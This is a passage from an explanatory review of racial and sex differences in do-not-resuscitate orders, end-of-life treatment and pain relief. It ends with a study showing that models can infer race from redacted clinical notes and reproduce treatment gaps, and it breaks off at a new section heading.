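Results from other groups of patients are mixed. In *Patient and hospital characteristics associated with do-not-resuscitate/do-not-intubate orders*, which covers 114,825 stroke patients in Taiwan, women had orders almost twice as often as men. *Characteristics of “do not resuscitate” orders among elderly patients receiving mechanical ventilation* reports that the adjusted analysis of this Taiwanese registry found more orders among women with ischemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery). *Do-not-resuscitate orders in patients with community-acquired pneumonia* found no difference between men and women among 1,317 patients.

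| Study | Patients | Women with an order | Men with an order | Result after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganti and colleagues | Brain hemorrhage | 49.6% | 30.0% | Not adjusted |
| Grundtvig and colleagues | Brain hemorrhage on blood thinners, first 24 hours | 52% | 34% | More orders for women |
| *Patient and hospital characteristics associated with do-not-resuscitate/do-not-intubate orders* | Stroke, Taiwan | 6.6% | 3.7% | More orders for women with ischemic stroke |
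| Perman and colleagues | Revived after cardiac arrest in hospital | 45.0% | 43.5% | More and earlier orders for women |
| Rachoin and colleagues | American hospital patients | 7.0% | 7.2% | More orders for women |
| *Do-not-resuscitate orders in patients with community-acquired pneumonia* | Pneumonia | 13.3% | 13.6% | Not adjusted |

### Age, marriage and living alone

The eight-year age difference probably explains part of the gap in the study by Ganti and colleagues. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on patients with severe brain injuries, reports that each additional year of age typically raises the chance of withdrawal by 2–6%. If age had the same effect on the odds of a DNR order, eight years would multiply them by roughly 1.17 to 1.59. That is well below 2.33, although age may affect DNR orders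 more strongly than withdrawal. In the Danish study, adjusting for age and the other factors removed only a small part of the gap.

Marriage and living arrangements could also matter. Women more often outlive their husbands, and a patient without a spouse may have nobody at the bedside to ask for full treatment. But Ganti and colleagues did not adjust for marital status or living alone, and neither did Grundtvig and colleagues or the two large American studies.

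*Aggressiveness of care following intracerebral hemorrhage* did record living arrangements, and 23.1% of the women lived alone, compared with 18.0% of the men. The women were also five years older on average and more often had dementia (6.1%, compared with 3.4% of men). The researchers did not adjust for living alone when they compared DNR and comfort care decisions, but no gap between women and men remained after they adjusted for dementia, earlier strokes and the severity of the hemorrhage. Living alone was therefore not needed to explain the gap in this group.

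Another way to account for living arrangements is to study only people who live in care facilities. *Epidemiology of Advance Directives in Extended Care Facility Patients* (Wall, Hiestand and Caterino, 2015) examined 754 such patients who came to an Ohio emergency department. About 20% of the women and 13% of the men had a DNR order. (The paper gives 10.5% and 6.0%, which are shares of all 754 patients.) The difference was no longer significant in a model that included age and whether the patient had a living will, a document stating which treatments a person would want.

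This doesn't show that age alone explains the gap, because a living will records a patient's wishes, and adjusting for it could also remove a difference caused by more women having refused CPR. In a more detailed model, men were less likely than women to have a DNR order among patients who had appointed someone to make medical decisions for them, but more likely among those who had not. Wall and colleagues could only guess why.

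The best evidence on marital status comes from two Swiss intensive care units, though it concerns patients' written refusals of CPR rather than do-not-resuscitate orders. In *Sex differences in advance directives and their clinical translation*, Amacher, Baumann and colleagues (2025) identified 313 patients with advance directives. Women and men had the same median age, 72, but 57% of the women were single, divorced or widowed, compared with 37% of the men. CPR was refused by 42% of the women and 25% of the men. After adjustment for relationship status, women still had twice the odds of refusing it (odds ratio 2.01, interval 1.23 to 3.28), and relationship status had no significant effect.

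These patients were unusual, since only 6% of those who spent more than two days in the units had a directive. Still, the result suggests that widowhood is not the main reason women refuse CPR more often. *Further deliberating the relationship between do-not-resuscitate and the increased risk of death* also recorded marital status for 1,504 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Taiwan. Neither sex nor marriage was associated with having a DNR order, but only 96 patients had one, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

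If women get DNR orders at an earlier stage of illness, more of them should survive to go home. *Characterizing patients issued DNR orders who are ultimately discharged alive* found this pattern among patients with DNR orders in Japan. Those who left hospital alive were more often women, even after the researchers adjusted for age. They could adjust only for what was in the medical records, so the women may simply have had less deadly illnesses, with fewer cases of cancer, for example.

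### Withdrawal of treatment after severe brain injury

Research on withdrawing life-sustaining treatment does not show a consistent difference between the sexes. Abboud and colleagues reviewed studies published up to August 2024 of adults with severe brain injuries. Only 20 of the 82 studies analyzed sex (elsewhere the review gives the total as 81). Eight found no significant association, seven found more withdrawal among women, and five found less.

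The review describes two studies in detail, and both found small effects. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, women had slightly higher odds of withdrawal (odds ratio 1.2, interval 1.0 to 1.3). Among patients with head injuries, women had slightly lower odds (0.91, interval 0.84 to 0.98), and withdrawal came later, after a median of three days instead of two. The review did not pool the results, so its count weights small and large studies equally. At least one of the five studies in the "less" group was a survey about an imaginary relative.

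These results are consistent with the findings on DNR orders. Staff can write a DNR order for almost any patient, but they can withdraw a ventilator only from someone who is on one. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have equally severe hemorrhages. On the first day, 30 women and 10 men receive orders against both resuscitation and intubation, so they never go on a ventilator. Doctors put the other 70 women and 90 men on ventilators and later withdraw them from 20 women and 40 men. Women have three times as many early orders, but doctors withdraw ventilators from 44% of the men who are on them, compared with 29% of the women. In total, doctors limit treatment for 50 patients of each sex.

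Whether this happens in practice is unclear. In the Danish study, women were no less likely than men to be intubated, despite their earlier DNR orders. Perman and colleagues also point out that some families agree to a DNR order in case the heart stops again but want all other treatment to continue. Their registry did not record withdrawal of treatment, so they could not tell how often an order led to it.

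A few studies have measured both DNR orders and withdrawal of treatment in the same patients. Physician's Weekly describes research by Purav Mody and colleagues on 4,875 people revived after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Women were more likely than men to have a DNR order (35.7% vs. 32.1%) and to have treatment withdrawn (32.8% vs. 29.8%). But these percentages aren't adjusted for the women's older age or the less favorable characteristics of their arrests.

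*Association of gender to outcome after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* looked at 864 patients who died in hospital after a cardiac arrest elsewhere. Of both the women and the men, 76% had a DNR order. Death followed withdrawal of treatment for 81% of the women and 76% of the men, a difference that could be due to chance. As with the Hispanic patients, comparing only patients who died can hide a difference in timing.

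### Race and sex together

Very little research reports DNR orders by race and sex together. Rachoin and colleagues give separate results for each, and Raymond-King and colleagues report no order rates by sex. The supplement to the paper by Perman and colleagues does contain the necessary counts, from which we can calculate these unadjusted rates for orders at any time after the cardiac arrest:

| Race or ethnicity | Women with an order | Men with an order |
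|---|---|---|
| White | 46.4% (8,703 of 18,774) | 44.5% (12,423 of 27,934) |
| Black | 44.3% (3,503 of 7,916) | 43.3% (3,476 of 8,022) |
| Hispanic, other or unknown | 39.5% (1,486 of 3,764) | 38.9% (2,104 of 5,410) |

White women had the highest rate. The gap between women and men was about two percentage points among White patients and one among Black patients, but the difference between these gaps could be due to chance. The racial gap is smaller here than in the figures for early orders, partly because these counts include late orders, which Black patients got more often. In the newer registry data, 15.3% of Black patients and 13.6% of White patients got an order more than 72 hours after the arrest.

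Perman and colleagues also tested whether the effect of sex depended on race, because earlier work on sepsis and heart failure had suggested it did. They planned to drop the interaction term from their models if it was not statistically significant, and the published results don't include it. They cite *Differences and Trends in DNR Among California Inpatients With Heart Failure* (Phadke and Heidenreich, 2016) as one of the studies that found more do-not-resuscitate orders for women.

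Sex is unlikely to distort the racial comparison much. Raymond-King and colleagues do not list it among their adjustments, and 45.4% of their Black patients were women, compared with 38.2% of their White patients. If women were three percentage points more likely than men to have an order within 12 hours, as in the older data, this imbalance would raise the rate for Black patients by only about 0.2 points relative to White patients. The study found a rate about four points lower for Black patients than for White patients.

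Two studies of older Americans examined race and sex together in end-of-life care, but neither measured DNR orders. *How Does the Intersection of Race and Gender Affect Hospice Care* (Suntai, 2022) found that Black women were the least likely to have hospice care at the end of life. *The Intersectional Impact of Race and Gender on End of Life* (Suntai, Noh and colleagues, 2023) examined pain, anxiety or depression, patients' autonomy and the overall quality of care in the last month of life.

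## Patients' wishes, clinicians' conduct and access to treatment

Hospital records show how often patients have do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders, but they seldom show what the patients wanted. American researchers asked patients with advanced cancer about their wishes and later recorded the care they received. Black patients wanted more intensive treatment than White patients and received it. But the difference in wishes did not fully explain the difference in care, and DNR orders seemed to keep White patients off life support more reliably than Black patients. Other possible causes are religion, mistrust of doctors, poor communication, bias among clinicians, and differences between the hospitals and nursing homes that patients use.

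### Wishes and care in a cancer cohort

In *Racial differences in predictors of intensive end-of-life care*, Loggers, Maciejewski and colleagues (2009) analyzed data on 68 Black and 234 White patients. Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and other American centers had interviewed the patients and followed them until they died. At the first interview, a median of 116 days before death, patients said what care they wanted near death, whether they had discussed it with a doctor and whether they had a DNR order. After each patient died, a caregiver described the care the patient had received. The researchers called that care intensive if the patient had CPR or went on a ventilator and then died in an intensive care unit.

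After adjustment, Black patients had three times the odds of receiving intensive care that White patients had (odds ratio 3.04). None of the White patients who had reported a DNR order received intensive care. Black patients with an order had somewhat lower odds of receiving it than those without one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.65, p = 0.62).

*Racial disparities in the outcomes of communication on medical care* (2010) covers 71 Black and 261 White patients from the same research. Near death, 19.7% of the Black patients and 6.9% of the White patients received life-prolonging care, although similar shares (35.3% and 38.4%) had discussed end-of-life care with a doctor. Black patients who had done so were more likely to have a DNR order, but Black patients with an order were no less likely to receive life-prolonging care than those without one (odds ratio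 1.57, p = 0.58).

These comparisons rest on very few people. In a larger group from the same project, 25% of Black patients and 45% of White patients reported a DNR order. At that rate, about 17 of the 68 Black patients in the 2009 paper would have had one. The published p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.1 to 3.5 for the odds ratio of 0.65 and 0.3 to 8 for the odds ratio of 1.57. With intervals this wide, an order may have protected Black patients substantially or not at all.

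Chance is less likely to explain the White patients' result. About 105 of them would have had an order, and if orders made no difference, we would expect around seven of the 105 to receive life-prolonging care, based on the 6.9% rate in the 2010 paper. The evidence of a racial difference is also somewhat stronger for discussions than for orders. The 2010 paper found that talking to a doctor was associated with a larger reduction in life-prolonging care for White patients than for Black patients (odds ratio 0.11, p = 0.04).

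Loggers and colleagues also concluded that White patients who wanted intensive care were about three times as likely to receive it as Black patients who wanted it. The published odds ratios do not support this. White patients who wanted intensive care had 13.2 times the odds of receiving it that other White patients had. For Black patients, the corresponding figure was 4.46. Dividing one by the other gives about three, but this compares how strongly wishes predicted care in each group, not how often patients got what they wanted. An invented example shows the difference:

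| Invented patients | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Received intensive care without wanting it | 1% | 5% |
| Received intensive care and wanted it | 12% | 19% |
| Odds ratio, wanted to not wanted | 13.5 | 4.5 |

Here, Black patients who want intensive care receive it more often than White patients who do, even though the odds ratio for White patients is three times as high. That ratio is high because so few White patients receive intensive care against their wishes. The senior author, Holly Prigerson, described the finding more accurately in Dana-Farber's press release *Black cancer patients less likely than whites to receive the end-of-life care*: "The disparity was in the effect of treatment preferences on care received".

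The release also explains why some Black patients' orders were not followed. In a few cases, a different friend or relative had taken over the patient's care during the illness. In others, the patient was taken to a hospital other than their usual one in a crisis. Doctors who had to decide quickly, without the paperwork, felt obliged to do everything possible. Prigerson suggested a central record system where any hospital could look up a patient's code status.

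Some patients may also have changed their minds. Among 325 American patients with advanced cancer, 68% received care that matched the wishes they had stated a median of 125 days before death. The other 32% include patients whose doctors did not follow their wishes and patients whose wishes changed. If Black patients more often decided in their last weeks to continue treatment, their earlier DNR orders would have looked ineffective even though doctors followed their current wishes.

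### Preference and religion

Black patients in the cancer cohort more often said they wanted doctors to do everything to keep them alive, even if they were going to die soon anyway, according to Dana-Farber's *Black patients with terminal cancer more likely to choose aggressive care*. Surveys of older Americans have also found that people in minority groups are more likely to prefer intensive treatment, and differences in social background only partly explain this. But most older people in every group would rather not die in a hospital or spend their last days on a ventilator, so a doctor who assumes that a Black patient wants everything done will often be wrong.

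Religion may account for some of the difference in wishes. Black patients in the cohort were much more likely to believe that God would ultimately determine what happened to them. Someone with this belief might refuse a DNR order because it seems to decide the matter in advance, though the belief could also make death easier to accept. Dana-Farber reported that neither religion nor treatment wishes explained the gap in intensive care. But the researchers measured both in interviews months before death, and adjusting for an imprecise measure removes only part of a factor's effect.

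Research without data on patients' wishes has found similar gaps in care. In *Evaluation of Racial Disparities in Hospice Use and End-of-Life Treatment Intensity*, Ornstein, Roth and colleagues (2020) used Medicare claims for 1,212 participants in a long-running national stroke study who died between 2013 and 2015. They excluded sudden deaths because those patients had no chance to choose hospice.

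| Care in the last six months of life | Black patients (378) | White patients (834) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospice for three days or more | 34.9% | 46.2% |
| Breathing tube or ventilator | 21.2% | 11.3% |
| CPR | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| Dialysis | 11.4% | 3.2% |
| Any intensive procedure | 34.7% | 17.8% |

The researchers adjusted for cause of death, other illnesses, age, income, education and several other factors. After these adjustments, Black patients had lower odds of hospice use (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.54 to 0.96) and nearly twice the odds of an intensive procedure (1.94, interval 1.40 to 2.70). Dialysis probably inflates the second figure, because many people receive it for years and kidney disease is more common among Black patients. But dialysis can't account for the whole difference, because there were also large differences in CPR and ventilation.

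Among people who died of cancer, Ornstein and colleagues found no significant racial difference on any measure. This seems to conflict with the Dana-Farber results, but the two may be compatible, because the cancer group included only 81 Black patients and a formal test did not show that the gap in intensive procedures varied by cause of death.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Documents Racial Differences in U.S. Hospice Use* (2020), which announced this research, said that Black patients "voluntarily seek" more intensive treatment. The paper itself has no data on what patients sought, and it acknowledges that the researchers could not tell whether treatment matched anyone's wishes. *Nationwide Analysis of Palliative Care Utilization Among Ischemic Stroke Hospitalizations* found that Black and Hispanic patients received less palliative care after a stroke than White patients did. It cites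 a 2025 American Heart Association statement that such inequities do not reflect patients' preferences, but its comparison of hospital stays cannot confirm that either.

*Influence of Race on Inpatient Treatment Intensity at the End of Life* found that, among patients who died in hospital, 37.7% of Black patients and 31.1% of White patients had an intensive procedure during that stay. Among survivors, the figures were 36.6% and 44.2%. Both differences remained after adjustment. The survivor data are harder to reconcile with a simple preference among Black patients for more treatment, which should have led them to receive more in both groups.

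The mix of procedures differed between the two groups, though. Black patients had more of the life-sustaining treatments that are common among people who die. They may have wanted more of these treatments and also had less access to procedures that help patients recover.

### Mistrust and communication

Mistrust, more than a wish for CPR, could lead a patient to refuse a DNR order. Someone who expects a hospital to treat Black patients worse may think that accepting the order means getting less care. Medicare's hospice rules can raise the same fear, because they require patients to give up treatment aimed at a cure. Ornstein and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Black patients who distrusted the medical system were less willing to forgo life-sustaining treatment.

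In the Dana-Farber cohort, however, Black and White patients reported similar trust in their physicians, so mistrust of this kind cannot explain the gap there. The question concerned doctors the patients already knew, and patients who trust their oncologist after months of treatment may still be wary of clinicians they don't know in an emergency department.

Trust may also depend on how doctors respond to families. *Racial Differences in Shared Decision-Making About Critical Illness* (Ashana, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) analyzed recordings of 39 meetings between intensive-care clinicians and the relatives of patients who had been on ventilators, 20 with Black families and 19 with White families. The recordings came from a trial at 13 American intensive care units. The meetings averaged 24 minutes with Black families and 22 with White families, and the two groups of relatives had similar health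 literacy.

Black relatives often expressed trust and gratitude, but clinicians seldom acknowledged either. One Black woman said she trusted the team and credited it with saving the patient's life. The clinician answered "Okay" and, after another compliment, asked if she had any questions. When a White man said he was confident that the team would do its best, the clinician promised to do so and described being personally invested in the patient's recovery. Clinicians also gave Black families less medical information and less sympathy. One clinician told a Black man who was frightened about nursing-home care that they would discuss it when the time came.

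Clinicians were also more likely to question Black families' wishes to continue treatment. One Black man with experience of medical work offered, with a relative, to look after his mother around the clock. The clinician replied that more than half of people as sick as his mother do not get better. A clinician agreed with a White woman who said that nobody would give up on the patient. If clinicians generally behave this way, their pressure should lead to more DNR orders for Black patients. The lower rate in hospital records would then mean that families resist the pressure, or that it makes them more determined to continue treatment.

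The analysts did not know the families' race when they coded the transcripts, but they knew it when they looked for patterns across them. The paper gives examples instead of counts, so we can't tell how large the differences were. The patients' illness scores were similar on average, but the prognosis in any two meetings may have differed. None of the clinicians was Black, so the study could not show whether Black clinicians would have responded differently.

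More conversation about end-of-life care does not seem to be enough to eliminate racial differences in treatment. *End-of-Life Care for Older Adults With Dementia by Race and Ethnicity* covers 259,945 Medicare patients who died with dementia between 2016 and 2019. After adjustment, doctors billed for advance care planning for 18.2% of Black patients and 16.4% of White patients, and Black patients also received more counseling about palliative care. Yet 14.3% of Black patients received CPR or mechanical ventilation in their last month, compared with 10.5% of White patients, and fewer used hospice (55.4% vs. 61.5%). Black patients may have received more counseling simply because they spent more time in hospital, since the racial differences in counseling disappeared when the researchers counted only conversations in offices and outpatient clinics.

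The quality of these conversations may matter more. Barnato and colleagues, who studied hospital patients with COVID-19, cite earlier research in which racial differences in code status tended to disappear among patients who had spoken to palliative care specialists. But patients who agree to see a specialist may already be more open to limiting treatment, and in New York the gap in DNR orders was about the same in hospitals with and without such specialists. Among the COVID-19 patients who died, the adjusted rate of billed planning conversations was 18% for Black patients and 26% for White patients, which is one sign of unequal contact, although the rates were nearly equal among all patients.

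### Nursing homes, hospitals and doctors

Black and White patients often receive care in different places, which seems to explain much of the racial difference in where nursing-home residents die. In *Racial disparities in in-hospital death and hospice use among nursing home residents*, Zheng, Mukamel and colleagues (2011) studied 49,048 long-term residents of 555 New York nursing homes who died between 2005 and 2007. Of the Black residents, 40.33% died in a hospital and 11.55% used hospice, compared with 24.07% and 17.39% of the White residents.

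The unadjusted odds ratio for dying in a hospital, calculated from these percentages, is 2.13 for Black residents compared with White residents. When the researchers compared residents of the same nursing home, it was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The same comparison changed the odds ratio for hospice use from 0.62 to 0.90 (interval 0.79 to 1.02). A home's racial mix was a strong predictor of hospital death, with each additional ten percentage points of Black residents raising the odds by 22%. A resident of either race in a home with 60% Black residents would therefore have about 2.7 times the odds of dying in a hospital as a similar resident in a home with 10%.

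Individual homes may still treat Black and White residents differently in some respects. Zheng and colleagues added risk factors to their models step by step, and attributed part of the raw difference to feeding tubes, DNR orders and orders not to send a resident to a hospital. If the final comparison also adjusted for these factors, it would miss any disparity that arises through them, for instance if staff discussed DNR orders less often with Black residents than with White residents.

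The dementia data allow a similar test, comparing patients of the same primary care physician. In this comparison, the gap between Black and White patients in CPR or ventilation narrowed from 3.8 to 2.9 percentage points. Their gap in hospice use did not narrow (6.1 points before and 6.3 after), but the smaller gap in hospice use between Hispanic and White patients almost disappeared, falling from 1.9 to 0.4 points.

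These results appear to conflict with those from New York, but a primary care physician is usually not the doctor who decides about a ventilator. Two patients of the same physician can live in different nursing homes and go to different hospitals in an emergency. The researchers adjusted for whether a patient lived in a nursing home, but not for which one, and compared patients within the same hospital region rather than the same hospital. Their results suggest that the choice of primary care physician explains little, but do not show how much the choice of institution explains.

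### Experiments with simulated patients

Doctors in real hospitals see Black and White patients who differ in many ways. Experiments can remove these differences by having actors play the same patient. In one, 33 hospital doctors from the Pittsburgh area treated a Black and a White patient with end-stage stomach or pancreatic cancer. Both patients had dangerously low oxygen and blood pressure and the same prognosis, and the researchers varied at random which one a doctor saw first. These were the decisions of the 32 doctors included in the paired comparison:

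| Doctor's action | Black patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the patient wanted a breathing tube | 28 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| Admitted the patient to intensive care | 14 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Inserted a breathing tube | 5 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Began comfort care only | 16 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a gap of ten percentage points. However, the doctors thought, on average, that a Black patient with end-stage cancer was less likely to want a DNR order in hospital than a White patient (a 51% chance versus 60%). They also greatly overestimated how many patients of either race wanted intensive treatment.

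Most of the doctors asked the patient, which may be why they did not act on these beliefs. Real patients are often unconscious or confused by the time someone raises the question, which gives doctors more room to rely on assumptions. The doctors also knew they were in a simulation, which could have made them more careful.

Doctors can also treat patients differently in conversation even when they reach the same decision. UPMC (2016), the health system affiliated with the University of Pittsburgh, described a small trial at the university in which actors played seriously ill patients. Doctors gave the Black patients less compassionate nonverbal cues than the White patients. UPMC suggested that this could be one reason why Black patients more often request life-sustaining treatment. Because the actors followed a script, the trial can't show how a doctor's posture or tone affects a real family's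 decision.

Studies of ordinary office visits have not always found the same pattern. *Non-verbal communication between primary care physicians and older patients* found no difference in White doctors' nonverbal behavior toward Black and White patients. Black doctors smiled more, touched more and had a more open posture with Black patients than doctors did on average in other pairings. Office visits lack the time pressure of a medical emergency, when doctors may be most likely to fall back on habit.

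*Racial Implicit Bias and Communication Among Physicians in a Simulated Environment* tested 64 doctors in a simulation designed to put them under stress. Each doctor saw one of nine actors, three Black and six White, and most took an Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how quickly people pair Black or White faces with positive or negative words. Researchers interpret a difference in speed as unconscious bias. Doctors with a stronger bias in favor of White people received better communication ratings from White actors. But the study team had revised the scenarios until they produced the disparities the team expected, so the result shows only that such differences can occur under stress and doesn't indicate how common they are.

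In *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race* (2021), Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues sent actors to doctors who had agreed to receive them at some point but did not know which visits were part of the experiment. The actors played men with advanced lung cancer whose bone pain persisted despite opioid medicine. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor either two Black or two White actors. The actors made 183 visits to 90 doctors, who identified them as actors in only 15% of visits.

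About 30% of visits by Black actors and 22% of visits by White actors ended without an opioid prescription, a raw difference that could be due to chance. The paper's main finding was that doctors with higher IAT scores tended to prescribe more often for White actors than for Black actors, while doctors with lower scores tended to do the opposite. The difference between these two patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.029). Conversations about pain followed a similar pattern, but conversations about prognosis, which matter more for a DNR order, did not.

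Fiscella and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two significant results could be due to chance. The doctors also took the IAT only after the visits, and those who had seen Black actors had higher average scores (1.02 vs. 0.79). Random assignment should have made the two groups similar, so either the difference arose by chance or the visits affected the scores.

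### Race and pain relief

Research in emergency departments mostly finds that Black patients receive less pain relief than White patients, whereas a general preference for more treatment would predict that they receive more. A meta-analysis cited in *Racial Disparities in Opioid Analgesia Administration Among Adult Emergency Department Patients* covered broken bones, back pain and other injuries, and found that non-White patients were less likely than White patients to receive any pain medicine, or an opioid in particular. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* describes a study of broken arms and legs in which Black patients received pain medicine less often even though they reported similar pain.

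American emergency departments prescribed more opioids after campaigns to improve pain treatment in the late 1990s, but White patients remained more likely to receive them. Young and Matthews (2026) review this research as background to their tests of language models in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* Opioids can cause addiction and overdose, so receiving fewer is not always worse for a patient. But for fractures or cancer pain, a lower prescribing rate for one group is hard to justify medically when patients have the same level of pain.

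One proposed cause is a set of false beliefs about Black people's bodies. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (2016), Hoffman and colleagues surveyed White laypeople, then White medical students and residents. The medical survey had 222 participants, according to *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024). About 40% of the first- and second-year students agreed that Black people have thicker skin than White people.

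Half of the medical trainees held false beliefs of this kind. They rated a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's and made less accurate recommendations for treating it. *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population* adds that the other trainees rated the Black patient's pain higher and showed no racial bias in their recommendations. An average across all trainees could therefore hide the effect, much as opposite tendencies among doctors with high and low IAT scores could cancel out. The survey links beliefs to judgments about cases but doesn't show how much those beliefs contribute to unequal treatment of real patients.

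Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found that White and Black Americans, including nurses and nursing students, assumed that Black people feel less pain. Their last two experiments traced this bias to assumptions about social status. Participants expected people who had lived with more hardship to feel less pain, and they associated hardship with being Black. If this explains the bias, correcting false ideas about skin or nerves might not remove it.

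Results are more mixed for people with advanced disease. *Does ethnicity affect pain management for people with advanced disease?* describes three palliative care studies that followed patients. One found that Black patients were less likely to receive opioids, and the other two found no difference. The review also includes a study in which Black patients were less likely to receive pain treatment from Black physicians, which prejudice among White doctors cannot explain.

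*A scoping review on the relationship between race/ethnicity and the receipt of supportive care medications during cancer treatment* describes two further studies that found no racial gap in opioid treatment, one of women with stage IV breast cancer and one of hospice patients with cancer. In the hospice study, Black and White patients received equally appropriate pain medicine, but Black patients were less likely to have an order for medicine to prevent constipation, a common side effect of opioids.

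### Sex and pain relief

Women often receive less pain relief than men in emergency departments. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 60% of women and 67% of men received pain medicine. The gap was wider for opioids, which 45% of women and 56% of men received. Women also waited longer. In *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department*, women with abdominal pain waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for their first dose. The sexes differed little in pain scores, urgency or final diagnosis, so a difference in medical need is unlikely to explain the delay.

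However, *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* notes that some emergency department studies found no difference between men and women, or found that women received more pain medicine. Young and Matthews also describe an experiment using simulated patients with low back pain, in which only female clinicians gave women higher ratings than men for antidepressants and referral to mental health care.

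Racial and sex differences in DNR orders are hard to explain by a single tendency to give some groups less care. Black patients and women both often receive less pain relief, but Black patients have fewer DNR orders than White patients and receive more life support before death, while women have at least as many DNR orders as men.

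## How clinical notes carry race and gender

Hospital notes seldom state a patient's race. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found it stated in only 4.3% of the discharge summaries they studied. A model trained on notes can still reproduce a racial disparity, because the rest of the text differs between Black and White patients.

Sometimes the notes record the unequal care itself, such as fewer meetings with Black families about resuscitation. Words with no bearing on the decision can also act as proxies for race. Suppose clinicians write fewer DNR orders for Black patients, and these patients' notes more often mention sickle cell disease or a Baptist church. A model trained on the notes can learn this association and predict a lower chance of a DNR order for any patient whose notes contain such words.

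### Recovering race from redacted notes

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested how well models can identify a patient's race from nursing notes after explicit mentions of race are removed. The notes came from two American hospitals and covered only patients who described themselves as Black or White. One set, from Boston, came from MIMIC-III, a widely used public database of intensive-care records.

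| Hospital | Patients | Notes | Black patients | Best model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 28,032 | 668,768 | 10% | 0.83 |
| Columbia University Medical Center, New York | 29,807 | 3,554,802 | 20% | 0.78 |

The researchers trained a simple model to predict race from the original notes, then read through the most predictive words to find ones to delete. They removed "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". In the New York notes, they also removed area codes, neighborhoods and hospital names that indicated race.

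The AUC in the table is the chance that a model gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen White one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The best model only counted how often each word appeared. Its AUC stayed above 0.7 in every group the researchers checked, including patients with diabetes, newborns in intensive care, and the patients with the most and the fewest other illnesses.

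The researchers also showed ten redacted Boston notes, five about Black patients and five about White patients, to 42 physicians. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. When they said they had "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time.

The survey was an uneven comparison of physicians and models. The researchers had picked four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model did no better than chance on these ten notes either. The best model also normally used all of a patient's notes, an average of 24 per patient in Boston, while the physicians had one. The survey does suggest that a clinician who checks a redacted note for racial information is unlikely to notice any.

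### The words that reveal race

Some of the words that best reveal a patient's race name illnesses more common among Black patients, such as sickle cell disease, asthma and high blood pressure. Others reflect religion or origin. In New York, "Baptist" and "Bible" suggested that a patient was Black, while "kosher", "Hebrew" and "Russian" suggested that a patient was White.

Words about skin were especially strong clues to race. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" were associated with White patients, although nurses should watch for these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may be missing them on darker skin. If so, a model trained on the notes would have less warning of skin damage in Black patients, regardless of how it handled race.

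The notes also describe families differently by race. Among married women in Boston, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, while "family members" appeared for 14% and 22%, respectively. This could matter for DNR orders, since clinicians often discuss them with relatives first. In one example, a model correctly predicted that a patient was Black from a note about arranging a family meeting. When the researchers added a sentence that began "Loving and caring", the model predicted that the patient was White. One chosen example can't show how often this happens, but the researchers report several like it.

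Deleting more words from the Boston notes, the 25 most revealing for each race, lowered the AUC for identifying race from 0.83 to 0.73. The many weaker clues that remained were together still enough to identify race fairly well.

### A simulated treatment gap

Adam and colleagues tested whether a model that can infer race would use it, in a simulation with real notes and an invented treatment. They took the redacted notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from Boston and randomly assigned half the patients an imaginary condition, such as acute pain, that made them eligible for the treatment. They then gave the treatment to a larger share of eligible White patients than eligible Black patients. With a gap of 10 percentage points, for example, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received it.

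The researchers trained a simple word-counting model on 80% of the patients to predict who got the treatment. The model received the notes and whether the patient had the condition, but not the patient's race. They tested it on the remaining patients and repeated this 100 times for each size of gap in the training data, from 10 to 50 points. A 10-point gap in the data led to a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, a 30-point gap led to a gap of nearly 10 points, and larger gaps in the data led to still larger gaps in the recommendations.

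The researchers attribute the predicted gap being about a third of the true gap to the model identifying race imperfectly, and some arithmetic shows that this is plausible. Suppose a model sorts equal numbers of Black and White patients by race with 80% accuracy, then predicts for each patient the average treatment rate of their assigned group. If the true rates are 70% for Black patients and 80% for White patients, the group labeled Black, which is 80% Black and 20% White, averages 72%. The group labeled White averages 78%. Black patients then get an average prediction of 73.2% and White patients one of 76.8%, a gap of 3.6 points instead of 10.

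The simulation used an artificial treatment gap and did not involve DNR orders. Treatment depended only on the random condition and on race, so a model could reproduce the gap only by picking up race from the notes. If a model reproduced the same third of the real gap, which is about four early DNR orders per 100 patients after a cardiac arrest, it would reproduce a little over one order per 100. But real notes also record the conversations and wishes that lead to an order, so a model trained on real orders could reproduce much more of the gap, including any part that reflects what patients wanted.

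### Doubting and blaming language

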